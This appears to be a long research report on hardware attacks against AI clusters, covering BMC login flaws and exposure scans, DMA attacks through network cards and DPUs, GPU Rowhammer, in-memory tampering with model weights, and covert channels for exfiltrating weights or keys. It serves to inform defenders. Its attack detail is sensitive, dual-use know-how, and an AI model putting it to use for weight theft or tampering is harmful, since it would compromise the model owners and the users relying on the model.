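According to Moore (2026) in *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, one BMC login lets an administrator control a server's power, install firmware updates, use the server's screen, keyboard, mouse and text console, and start it from virtual USB drives.

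HD Moore told a conference audience that baseboard management controllers (BMCs) were "a sanctioned backdoor" to the real hardware. He co-founded runZero, which sells software for finding devices on networks, so he benefits from concern about forgotten devices.

Accounts with few rights can also do damage. In the firmware Moore examined, 19 of 22 product entries listed the lowest account level as sufficient to open the server's text console. He points out that a device may enforce stricter rules than its firmware lists, and checking this would require separate tests.

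The BMC keeps running when the server is off and stops only when someone cuts the mains supply, so shutting down a suspicious server has no effect on a BMC implant.

### The BMC's network and its paths to the host

A BMC is safer when it has its own network port, cabled to a separate management network. If it shares a port with the server, it sits behind firewall rules written for the server, and the operator may not realise it is there. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* explains how this leads to accidental exposure. If a BMC's configuration resets, it can request a new address on whatever network its port is connected to, which may be public.

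Waisman and Soler's 2018 white paper *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* considers attacks that start from the management network, from the BMC, or from the host server that the BMC controls.

An attacker on the network can take over a BMC with a password or through a flaw in its login, and can then start the host from another disk image, type on its console or change its startup settings. Guo and Tomlinson name a successful BMC attack as one way to reach the UEFI firmware. Some BMCs can also read the host's memory directly. In 2019, researchers used this access on HPE's iLO 4 to recover the NotPetya malware's encryption keys from a server the malware had locked. An attacker could steal data the same way, and the server's operating system would not detect it.

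The third route is an internal channel that, on many machines, lets a program with full rights on the host send commands to the BMC without a password. The program can add a BMC account or install firmware. An attacker who breaks into an ordinary Linux server can therefore often get into its BMC and, from there, reach the management network. Moore notes that companies that rent out whole servers disable this channel for that reason.

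Moore adds that an attack could also start from a part inside the server, which matters more for the supply chain. Network cards, power supplies and riser boards connect to the BMC over a management bus. As in the USB exchange, the BMC requests a description from each part and reads the reply, and it accepts any part on the bus. Moore found errors in the code that reads these replies. A counterfeit card or a second-hand riser could exploit such an error to attack the BMC from inside. He presents this as a possibility and names no case of it happening.

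Getting from the network to the host is still difficult on some products. In a second version of his talk, given at DEF CON, Moore called the results mostly complete but "spotty". Reading and writing host memory was easy on iLO 4 but much harder on newer chips, where the IOMMU can block it. An attacker who already has administrator rights on the BMC can get around this by restarting the server from a virtual drive, although users may notice the interruption.

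### USB devices that do not physically exist

BMC makers offer virtual USB drives so that an administrator can install an operating system remotely. The administrator chooses a disk image on a laptop, and the BMC presents it to the server as a USB drive plugged into one of its ports. A virtual keyboard works the same way.

In 2019, Eclypsium disclosed a set of flaws, which it named USBAnywhere, that let attackers remotely attach virtual USB devices to servers with Supermicro X9, X10 and X11 boards. The boards' management controllers accepted unencrypted passwords and poorly protected much of the other traffic. On the X10 and X11, an attacker could sometimes get in without a password by inheriting the login of an administrator who had just disconnected.

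An attacker could then attach a virtual drive to steal files, start the server from a malicious disk image or type commands rapidly, as a USB Rubber Ducky does. Eclypsium found the service open to the internet on more than 47,000 BMCs in over 90 countries. Supermicro released new firmware and advised customers to keep BMCs on a private network.

The attack has the same effects as a BadUSB device but works over the network, so gluing the USB ports shut or posting a guard at the door does not prevent it. A fake keyboard can do little without an open session or a restart, but the attacker can also use the BMC to restart the server. An operator who does not use virtual media can switch the feature off, though an intruder with administrator rights on the BMC can usually switch it on again.

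### iLOBleed and ransom notes

iLOBleed is the clearest case of a BMC implant in use. According to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported it on 28 December 2021. Amnpardaz had first seen it in 2020, and only in Iran. iLOBleed was the first known implant in HPE's iLO firmware, and its operators could use it to wipe the server's disks.

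iLOBleed protected itself by faking firmware updates. When an administrator installed a new version, the implant blocked the installation and reported success. Moore draws the general lesson that a BMC reports its own firmware version, so a successful update message proves little once someone has altered the firmware. The attackers did leave a visible clue, because the login page on infected machines did not look the way it should. An administrator could spot the infection on the screen, and a more careful attacker would have corrected the page.

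Ordinary criminals use BMCs too, usually with less skill. In 2018, iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* reported on a server whose iLO 4 displayed a demand for two bitcoin. In a 2026 scan, the security firm Lava found a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin on another iLO 4 login page. The attacker had clearly got into the BMC and edited the page, but nobody has confirmed that they encrypted anything on that server.

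### Cloudborne and the next tenant

In its 2019 Cloudborne research, Eclypsium tested whether one customer's firmware changes stay on a rented server when it passes to the next customer. Its team rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer service, made a harmless change to the BMC firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the server. The team later rented the same machine, which it recognised by the serial number. IBM's clean-up had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware.

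IBM rated the problem as low severity, which Eclypsium disputed. IBM said it had begun to reinstall factory firmware on every BMC, even those that already reported the current version, and to erase the BMC's logs and set new passwords before handing a server to a new customer. This remedy is sound as long as the old firmware cannot fake the reinstallation as iLOBleed did.

The experiment covered one provider seven years ago, so it does not show that GPU rental companies have the same problem today. Their customers can do little to find out. Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and Tikale (2019) wrote that cloud tenants see very little of a provider's internal operations and have to trust both its honesty and its competence. Lambda, which rents out GPU servers, describes two sensible precautions. It says that it operates the BMC itself to monitor the hardware and control how each server starts, and that it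 restricts what the customer's side can do to the network card that provides the server's boot drive.

### A login bypass on the list of exploited flaws

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, which many server brands use for their BMCs. An attacker could bypass the login by sending a web request with a forged header, and gain full control of the BMC. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium confirmed it on servers including HPE's Cray XD670, which has eight GPUs for AI work.

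On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Moore describes it as the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA adds a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of exploitation. It did not say who had used this one or against whom, so the entry does not show whether any attack reached an AI company.

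According to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, a news article on the listing, Eclypsium believes attackers could combine several BMC flaws to place an implant in the firmware, collect stored passwords and move on to other machines. These were possibilities, since Eclypsium had no public details of the attacks either.

### How Supermicro's signature check failed

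To sign a BMC's firmware image, the maker runs its contents through a hash function and signs the resulting short value with a secret key. Changing the contents changes this value. The BMC repeats the calculation and compares its result with the signed value.

Supermicro's check relied on a table inside each firmware image that listed which parts the BMC should measure. An attacker could edit the table so that the BMC measured an untouched copy of the original code, stored elsewhere in the file. The result matched the signature without the attacker needing the secret key, and the BMC then ran the altered code from the usual place.

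Nvidia's security team found the first flaw of this kind, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. That September, the firmware-security company Binarly reported that the fix was incomplete (CVE-2025-7937) and that a related flaw (CVE-2025-6198) could be used to bypass a board's root of trust. Supermicro issued further updates. In 2026 Binarly announced two more flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, which also let an attacker install malicious BMC firmware. It didn't explain their cause in the announcement. Binarly, which sells firmware scanning, also warned that implants could survive the clean-up between customers and expose AI models.

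All of these attacks first require administrator access to the BMC. An attacker with a stolen password can use the flaws to install an implant that remains after the operator changes the password.

A working signature check might not be enough, because a BMC stores more than firmware. Moore found that on several generations of one maker's boards, an attacker could make the BMC run their code at every start by restoring a doctored backup of its settings. The firmware stayed unchanged, and a reset did not remove the code.

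### Counting exposed BMCs

Most BMCs support IPMI, a protocol from the late 1990s for managing servers remotely. Version 2.0 has a weakness that the researcher Dan Farmer described in 2013. When someone begins to log in, the BMC sends them a hash, a value calculated from the account's password, before checking their identity. An attacker can test password guesses against the hash on another computer, so the BMC records no failed logins. The standard requires this reply, so manufacturers can't remove the weakness without violating it.

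Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 36,872 BMCs that answered IPMI requests from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 still gave out a password hash before login. On 2,340, the hash for a named account such as ADMIN matched a password from a public word list. Another 6,240 answered to an empty username with a weak password.

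BTW Media, which dates the scan to 6 May, cautions against reading too much into these numbers. Lava counted internet addresses on one day, and an address may represent several servers, or none by the following week. Lava did not log in, and a matching password does not prove that an intruder used it.

Lava also showed that unique factory passwords are weaker than they look. Supermicro stopped shipping every BMC with the same password and now prints a different one on each machine. Each password is ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations. Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour. HPE's factory passwords have eight characters, and a server with eight GPUs in Lava's laboratory tried every such combination of capital letters and digits in 32 seconds.

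The scan's only direct evidence about AI infrastructure comes from two Supermicro servers at an American GPU rental company that permits such tests. Lava recovered the factory passwords of both servers and reported the problem, and the rental company closed the exposure the same day or soon after. Supermicro accepted that the attack was plausible, repeated its advice to change factory passwords and said it would consider longer factory passwords for future hardware.

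Moore's survey for runZero was broader. His team combined Shodan searches with IPMI probes of the whole public internet, then ran its own scanning program on the devices that answered. It also ran the same tests on an anonymised sample of devices inside its customers' networks.

| | Lava, public internet | runZero, public internet | runZero, internal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices in the survey | 36,872 | 125,430 | 130,448 |
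| Answered IPMI | 36,872 | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Gave out a password hash | 24,650 (67% of those answering) | 23,288 (46%) | 61,817 (85%) |
| Open to attack with no password, counting only older flaws | Not measured | 2.0% of devices | 8.3% |
| The same, including runZero's new flaws | Not measured | 22.9% | 29.2% |

The two public surveys found nearly the same number of BMCs that give out hashes, roughly 24,000. That figure seems reliable, although the surveys are not fully independent because both relied partly on Shodan.

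The percentages in the last two rows are less certain. More than a fifth of the devices that responded to runZero on the public internet were decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Moore left them in the total. Without them, the public rate of 22.9% would be roughly 29%, about the same as the internal rate. In his DEF CON version, Moore also counted default and weak passwords, which raised the earlier rates to 8% for public devices and 12% for internal ones. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives different totals, with 86,000 exposed BMCs and 120,000 internal devices.

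The internal column matters more for an AI company, because a well-run cluster has no BMCs on the public internet. The sample includes only runZero's customers, who may not resemble the operators of large GPU clusters. These customers had bought a product for finding such devices, so other companies could be doing worse.

Factory passwords were also in use on the internal networks. Moore recovered 694 from HPE servers at 84 organisations. Nearly all were on the old iLO 4, where about 9% of the BMCs that gave out an administrator's hash still had the factory password. This doesn't show that newer models are safe, because his team tried only eight-digit passwords, and many machines have factory passwords that include letters.

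The jump in the last row comes from new flaws, part of a set of 123 that Moore's team confirmed in products from 31 makers. Most require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in three makers' firmware, start without one. The team did the work between 1 July and 2 August 2026 with heavy use of AI language models, and attackers can use similar tools. runZero lists OpenBMC and products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI and Fujitsu among those affected, and is withholding details while makers prepare fixes. On 15 September it disclosed critical OpenBMC login flaws in a blog post, also called *Lights Out*, by a researcher who signs as todb. These flaws matter particularly for AI clusters because, according to Moore, Nvidia, Supermicro's newest servers and the largest cloud companies all use OpenBMC.

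### From one BMC to the whole cluster

One compromised BMC can threaten a whole cluster if every BMC is on the same management network, which is the simplest design. The BMCs can then reach each other, and a firewall at the network's edge keeps outsiders away but does not inspect traffic between them.

An intruder on one BMC can therefore request a password hash from every other BMC. Operators buy identical servers by the thousand, so a flaw that works on one will probably work on the rest. Many also set one password for the whole fleet. IPMI makes that habit riskier because it requires each BMC to store its passwords in recoverable form. Every copy of Supermicro's BMC firmware contains the same key for encrypting stored passwords, so anyone with the public firmware file can decrypt an exported password database.

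The intruder could then switch off thousands of servers at once or install an implant in each. Guo and Tomlinson note that even one failed server can set off a chain of failures that halts weeks of training. They also report that storage servers have BMCs, so the intruder could use the same network to reach the machines that hold saved models.

Express Computer points out that customers who rent dedicated GPU servers may still share the provider's management network. It says one customer could "in theory" break into a BMC from its host and move from there to a server that a competitor is renting. No public report describes such an attack on a GPU cloud, though each step has worked separately in research or in real attacks. The attacker would also need the provider to have left both the channel between host and BMC and the shared network open.

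Moore recommends breaking this chain in several places. Wherever the hardware allows, he would turn IPMI off and use Redfish, a newer management protocol, though Redfish has flaws of its own, including the one on CISA's list. He would also disable the channel from the host to the BMC and give every BMC a unique username and password. He suggests putting each BMC on its own virtual network where possible, so that it can communicate only with the management servers. Separating the BMCs this way helps even against undiscovered flaws, but it would make the management servers the best target in the cluster, because each of them still has to reach every BMC.

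## Attacks through network cards, data processing units and GPUs

Network cards, data processing units (DPUs) and GPUs are also small computers inside a server, and putting each baseboard management controller (BMC) on its own network does not prevent attacks through them. They have direct memory access (DMA), so an attacker who controls one may be able to read or change a model's weights without breaking into the operating system. The evidence that this works on AI hardware comes from researchers' demonstrations, and no AI company has publicly reported such an attack.

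### How a card reads the server's memory

A network card sends data in four steps.

1. The operating system places the data in memory.
2. The card's driver writes the data's address and length into a list that it shares with the card.
3. The card reads the list, fetches the data from that address and sends it.
4. The card marks the item as finished, and the operating system reuses the memory.

These steps don't restrict the card to the addresses on the list. An operating system relies on checks in the main processor to keep one program out of another's memory, but a card's requests don't pass through the processor. Without another barrier, a card with malicious firmware can read passwords and encryption keys, or overwrite the operating system's code while it runs.

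The IOMMU provides that barrier. It sits between the cards and memory and holds a table of the addresses each card may use. The driver adds a permission to the table before step 2, and the operating system removes it after step 4. The IOMMU rejects any request without a permission. It cannot stop a device that only listens to signals on the memory bus or on PCI Express (PCIe), the connection most cards use, because such a device makes no requests.

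*Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) describes two gaps in this scheme. Each permission covers at least a whole page of memory, usually 4,096 bytes, so a card that needs one packet can also access whatever else is on the page. A permission can also last too long, because removing it takes time. A data-centre card running at 40 gigabits a second can transfer up to 60 million packets a second, and removing every permission promptly can cut throughput on demanding work by up to 80%.

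The IOMMU slows GPUs more than network cards because it caches only a small number of recent address translations. A network card mostly reuses the same small regions of memory, but the GPU workloads that Markettos and colleagues measured accessed addresses scattered widely across memory. Operators who want speed therefore have a reason to leave the IOMMU off.

Earlier researchers also attacked computers during startup, before the operating system had switched on the IOMMU. One of them changed the startup tables so that the operating system did not detect the IOMMU.

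### Thunderclap: a network card that worked and spied

Before *Thunderclap*, most DMA attack tools scanned memory, and an active IOMMU blocked them. Markettos and colleagues programmed a chip to behave like a common Intel network card. The chip sent and received real traffic, so the operating system loaded a driver for it and gave it the same memory permissions as any other network card. They tested it on laptops, desktops and a server board.

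Their scenarios included a hardware supply-chain attack, in which someone adds data-stealing functions to a network card's firmware at the factory or in transit. They also cite earlier research in which specially written packets exploited flaws in a network card's firmware. An attacker could therefore remotely take over some cards even after an honest maker had delivered them.

| Operating system | IOMMU in the tested versions | What the fake card could do | Response |
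|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and Pro | Not used | Read and change all memory | Microsoft added protection against Thunderbolt devices on machines shipped with Windows 10 version 1803 |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Used only by an optional security feature | Reach almost all memory outside the protected area | Same |
| macOS | On by default | Read decrypted VPN traffic; run programs with full rights | Apple blocked the second attack in version 10.12.4 but left some data exposed |
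| FreeBSD | Off by default | With the IOMMU on, redirect the kernel to code of the attacker's choice | The project said malicious peripherals were outside its threat model |
| Linux | Off by default | With the IOMMU on, read kernel data and VPN traffic, and on some machines all memory | Intel's changes turned the IOMMU on for Thunderbolt ports and disabled the feature behind the worst attack |

The Linux results matter most for AI clusters. The tested driver requested 2,048 bytes per packet, so the other half of the page could go to another part of the kernel. On one machine, that half contained a table of functions that rewrite the addresses on network packets. A malicious card could have changed the table to send traffic to an attacker. The fake card could also delay step 4 by never reporting that it had finished. Linux then kept the permission open, and the card read new data passing through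 the same page.

The worst attack used Address Translation Services (ATS), an optional PCIe feature that lets a device translate addresses itself. A request marked as already translated skips the IOMMU's check. Linux enabled ATS for any device that advertised support for it, so the fake card did so and gained unrestricted access to memory. Of the machines tested, only the server and one laptop supported ATS. PCIe has a control that can block requests marked as translated, but it was off by default.

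Most of these fixes concern Thunderbolt, an external connector found mainly on laptops. A server's network cards and GPUs sit in internal slots, where the operating system usually treats them as trusted. Linux's security team told Markettos and colleagues that the problems were hard to solve in general because people use Linux in many different environments.

Seven years later, operators still can't assume that the IOMMU is on. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that says it is disabled by default in startup settings. An operator has to check whether the IOMMU and ATS are on for each server model. Even with a correctly configured IOMMU, a card can misuse the memory it shares with its driver.

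### The BlueField-3 bootkit

Nvidia sells its BlueField DPUs partly as a defence against compromised servers. A BlueField card handles networking and security on its own processors, and Nvidia claims this protection keeps working after an attacker takes over the host. The newest generation, BlueField-4, is in every compute and storage system of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

The isolation is useful, but it also makes the DPU a good place to hide malicious code, because security software on the host can't inspect it. The DPU can often still be used to inspect the host. One security service described in Nvidia's *Networking Solutions* uses the card to examine a running machine's memory for signs of attack, and an attacker who controlled the card would want the same access.

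BlueField cards have a signed startup sequence. According to Nvidia's documentation, its root of trust is a program fixed in the chip that compares the public signing key with a value stored permanently in the chip's fuses. UEFI Secure Boot should later reject altered boot loaders and operating system files, according to Nvidia's *Secure Boot*. Nvidia's *DPU Mode Installation* lists switching off UEFI Secure Boot as an optional step. The BlueField-3 can also sign a record of the firmware it has loaded, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

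At the CanSecWest security conference in 2026, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael presented a way to bypass UEFI Secure Boot on the BlueField-3. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, they say they used it to build the first known DPU bootkit, and then launched a DMA attack from the card against its host. Jesse Michael had also worked on the Lenovo webcams, another case in which an attached device was used to attack its computer.

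Like an implant in the boot chip, a DPU bootkit would survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the drives. The conference abstract does not explain the flaw, how an attacker first gets onto the card, or whether the host's IOMMU was on. It supports the claim that the BlueField-3's startup check had a flaw, but it doesn't show how many real servers the DMA attack would work on.

### Changing a model's answers from the DPU

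In October 2026 Eclypsium moved from attacking the host to attacking the model running on it, by changing the model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia computing platform while the model was in use. Eclypsium shared the research with CNN, and Scripps News carried CNN's report. In one test, the model then gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

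The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the server's DPU or BMC, and someone must have disabled certain security settings. The BMC is a plausible way in, since an Nvidia team testing one BMC found that it could rewrite the host's startup settings and turn off Secure Boot. An attacker who controls the DPU can change the model in less than a minute, according to Eclypsium, and the user sees nothing unusual.

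Nvidia told CNN it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. It said strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says how well they work depends on how operators configure them. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Two outside specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible. One was Joe FitzPatrick, who had been uneasy about Bloomberg's Supermicro article. He said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks and that he saw no reason to doubt the results. His comment is compatible with Nvidia's reply, since the attacks use an old method on a new target.

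CNN's report omits several details that an operator would need: the model's name and size, which settings were off (the IOMMU is an obvious candidate), and whether the weights were in the server's main memory or the GPU's own memory. The location matters because a large model keeps its weights in GPU memory while it runs, and a DPU may need further permissions to reach them there. Without these details, the demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible on a weakly configured server, but weak evidence that it would work on a well-run cluster.

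Checking the file of saved weights before loading it is a common precaution, but it would still not detect this attack, which changes only the copy in memory. Reloading the model would restore the correct weights, although an attacker who still controlled the DPU could change them again.

### How Rowhammer flips bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips that an attacker can exploit with ordinary software, without altering hardware or firmware. Exploiting it is therefore not a supply-chain attack, but it can produce some of the same results as a malicious card.

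A memory cell stores a 1 or a 0 as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The GDDR6 memory in many graphics cards therefore refreshes every row of cells at least once every 32 milliseconds. Reading one row over and over makes the neighbouring rows lose charge faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. A program that reads only its own memory can therefore change data belonging to someone else.

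Memory makers try to prevent this by tracking the rows that programs read most often and refreshing their neighbours early. The chip can track only a few rows, so attackers also read many decoy rows until it no longer tracks the ones used in the attack.

Error-correcting code (ECC) is a second defence. The GPU stores check bits with the data and uses them to repair one flipped bit in a small block or detect two. Three flips can look like one, in which case the GPU changes the wrong bit and continues with bad data. ECC in GDDR6 takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, so some users turn it off.

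### From wrecked models to control of the server

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. They tested Nvidia's A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 that cloud companies also rent out. With ECC off, they found eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tried.

Flipping one bit was enough to ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for the exponent, which sets the number's scale. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. When the researchers did this to five image-recognition models, accuracy fell by 56% to 80%.

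This attack is much cruder than Eclypsium's. The attacker can flip only the weak bits in that particular card, and must get the victim's weights stored over one of them. The attacker also needs to share the GPU with the victim, which some cloud services allow. A model that suddenly gives nonsense is also easy to notice.

Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, targeted the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. These tables record which memory each program may use, and an entry can refer to the GPU's own memory or to the server's. An attacker who flips a bit in the right entry can gain control of the tables and then reach the server's memory by DMA. All three attacks gave full control of the host. According to Schneier's post, the first two required the IOMMU to be off, while GPUBreach worked with it on.

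ECC still stopped all of them, and Nvidia recommended it as the main defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that ECC was not enough either. Earlier attacks read the target rows little or no more often than the decoys. The GPU also merges repeated requests for the same data, which weakens the hammering. GPUThor avoids this merging and reads the target rows far more often, so it causes many more bit flips.

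The table uses the comparison by Lin and colleagues, with details of GeForge from Schneier. The flip counts are for the A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Cards | Flips per gigabyte | Main result | Does the IOMMU stop it? | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Ruined image models | No; it stays in GPU memory | Yes |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 | Control of the host | Yes | Yes |
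| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Control of the host | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Control of the host | Yes | Yes |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host | No | Not reliably |

GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor come from the same University of Toronto group, which took rival teams' figures from their papers rather than repeating their experiments. Results also vary widely between cards, with GPUThor causing about 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the A5000 and about 73,000 on the A4000. With ECC off, the whole attack on the host took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes on the four cards, while GPUHammer's method took almost 22 hours on the A6000.

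### What GPUThor did with error correction on

Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on their own A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud company that gave them no way to enable it. Across four banks, the campaign produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple bit flip that it corrected wrongly without raising an alarm.

The silent error gave the researchers control of the host even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the GPU stops every program, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, and a program can use the corrupted data in the meantime. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions suitable for an attack. The attack using detected errors needed the IOMMU to be off, and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the location of one piece of data in the host's memory.

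Finding usable errors on the A6000 took about four days, although the final stage of the attack took under two minutes. The attack assumes that nobody else is using the GPU. With ECC on, an attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier job, because hammering crashed the card about once an hour and each crash required a reset.

ECC is still worth having because it lengthened the attack from about a minute to several days and blocked the four earlier attacks. Hammering also produces a burst of corrected errors that can warn the operator, although the card's error counter largely stops counting after a few thousand. Using ECC and the IOMMU together leaves only the silent errors, of which the researchers found one.

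The researchers told Nvidia and the large cloud companies about GPUThor in April 2026. Nvidia asked them to keep it private until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a security notice.

### Training GPUs use different memory

None of the five attacks has worked on the GPUs that train large models. Those GPUs, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on cards with HBM, cards with GDDR6X and newer cards with GDDR6, and found no bit flips on any of them.

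HBM is also vulnerable in principle. The *GPUHammer* paper cites laboratory tests in which an older type, HBM2, began to flip bits after a row was opened about 20,000 times. GPUThor needed about 12,300 openings on the A6000's GDDR6. The attack may therefore have failed on HBM cards because the memory has better internal protection, or because the researchers had not yet adapted the attack to it. The first GPU attack is only a year old, and the number of flips on the A6000 has since risen about 7,000-fold.

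Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can limit some of the damage by stopping only the program affected by a memory error and leaving the others running. The latest memory types, including HBM3, also have error correction inside the memory chip. Lin and colleagues expect triple flips to remain a danger if anyone can produce them on these GPUs, because the main ECC scheme would still miss them.

For now, the concern for an AI company is its smaller machines, because cards with GDDR6 are common in researchers' workstations and in rented servers that run finished models. The attacker only needs permission to run a program on the GPU, which a malicious software package could provide. After taking control of a workstation, they could obtain its user's passwords and access rights for the cluster.

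### What outsiders know about GPU firmware

Recent Nvidia GPUs store some of their firmware in a flash chip on the card. Another part comes with the driver, which loads it into the GPU at every startup, so a driver update can replace that part without rewriting the flash chip.

Nvidia signs this firmware, but outsiders know less about how the GPU checks the signature than about the BlueField's startup sequence. No one has publicly documented a firmware implant in a data-centre GPU. That is only mildly reassuring, because few people outside Nvidia have the tools to look for one.

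Signing the code also doesn't protect all the data stored beside it. During the GPUThor tests, the A6000 was set to retire each row of memory that had an uncorrectable error. Lin and colleagues prevented this by rewriting the InfoROM, a small store on the card for settings and fault records, so that they could keep attacking the same rows. They owned the card and had full access to the machine, and they did not change the firmware. A dealer in used GPUs has the same access, so a clean fault record doesn't prove that a used card's memory is sound.

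## What an attacker could steal or alter in a training cluster

An attacker who has tampered with a network card, a boot chip or an administrator's workstation must take further steps to steal the model's weights, alter the model or disrupt its training. Disruption takes the fewest, because stopping a few machines can be enough. Stealing the weights requires getting a very large file out of the data centre, and changing the model's behaviour in a particular way requires knowing a good deal about the model.

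The table lists the steps an attacker would still have to take from each foothold. These steps follow from how each attack works, and researchers have demonstrated only some of them on AI hardware.

| Foothold | To steal weights | To alter the model | To disrupt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake keyboard on an administrator's workstation | Reach the storage zone with the administrator's rights, then send the weights out | Swap a saved checkpoint for an altered one and get past any check on the file | Nothing more, if the administrator manages servers |
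| Malware on a USB drive | Spread to the storage servers, then get the weights back across the air gap | Spread to the saved checkpoints | Wipe or damage the files within reach |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Get into the host server, find the weights and send them out | Get into the host and find the right weights | Nothing more; the BMC can switch the server off |
| Boot chip | Plant a program that works under Linux, then find a way out | Plant a program that changes weights or results | Stop the server from starting |
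| Network card or data processing unit (DPU) | Collect the model piece by piece from memory or traffic, then send it out | Get past the IOMMU and find the right weights | Drop or delay traffic |
| Trojan in a GPU | Find a route out, since the chip has none of its own | Work out which calculation belongs to which part of the model | Activate the trigger |

### Moving a terabyte

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The number of seconds a thief needs to transfer it is 8 trillion divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

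| Route | Speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| USB link to a portable drive | 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| Ordinary network connection | 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| Leak hidden in other traffic | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| Slow covert channel | 1,000 bit/s | About 250 years |

These times are for a connection that runs at full speed throughout, and many portable drives can't write that fast. The thief could halve the times by rounding each weight to 4 bits, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. A training checkpoint is often several times larger than the model because it also holds data needed to resume training, but a thief who only wants to run the model can leave that data behind.

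Physical access is so dangerous because 13 minutes is short enough that a contractor who can log in to a storage server and attach a drive could leave with the whole model after one visit. What an attacker could steal also depends on the machine's place in the cluster. The storage zone holds complete checkpoints, but a tampered card in a training machine may have access to only part of the weights at a time, because training splits a large model across many machines.

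A thief working over the network has to choose between speed and secrecy. Copying a terabyte in two hours produces a burst of traffic that a monitoring system should notice. At 1 Mbit/s the copy would take about three months, but it would be much harder to detect because a company with a popular model already sends large amounts of data to its customers. Many intruders have gone undetected for that long. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security AI data centres could limit the rate of traffic through their gateways. This works against weight theft because the weights are so large.

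### When a slow channel is enough

A slow channel is useful to a thief who already has the encrypted weights, perhaps from a stolen drive, a copied backup or traffic recorded between two data centres. The thief then needs only the key, which is typically 256 bits long and takes about a quarter of a second to send at 1,000 bit/s.

According to RAND, many experts think it infeasible to leak full weights through a computer's physical emissions, but an attacker could leak a key that decrypts the weights or a credential that gives access to them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks are.

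Using a separate key for each file or drive gives limited protection, because an attacker could send a thousand keys in just over four minutes at 1,000 bit/s. Keeping the keys in a dedicated device that decrypts data without releasing the keys is more effective, though a server that reads encrypted drives itself usually has a working key in its memory.

Research know-how is also small enough to steal through a slow channel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A page of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits, which a 1,000 bit/s channel can send in 24 seconds.

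### Covert channels in the laboratory

A covert channel sends data through something not meant for communication, such as a cable's radio emissions or a blinking light. Each channel below works only if malware is already running on the isolated machine, and nearly all also need a receiver nearby.

The longest-range examples use radio. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) displayed specially made images that caused the computer's video cable to emit signals in the format of LoRa, a long-range radio system for sensors and other small devices. Ordinary LoRa receivers picked up the data from up to 87.5 metres away or at up to 21,600 bit/s, but not both at once. The monitor could stay dark during the transmission. Training servers normally have no video cable attached unless a technician connects a portable monitor, so administrators' workstations are more exposed.

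The memory chips in every server can also act as a radio transmitter. In *RAMBO* (2024), a receiver 3 metres away picked up 1,000 bit/s, with 2% to 4% of bits wrong. To reach 7 metres, the sender had to slow to 100 bit/s. BitJabber, the fastest channel that Sun and colleagues list, also uses memory and reaches 100,000 to 300,000 bit/s within 3 metres. It is the only channel here that could plausibly carry a whole model, but a terabyte would take about ten months at the top speed, and the thief would have to keep a radio receiver next to the server throughout.

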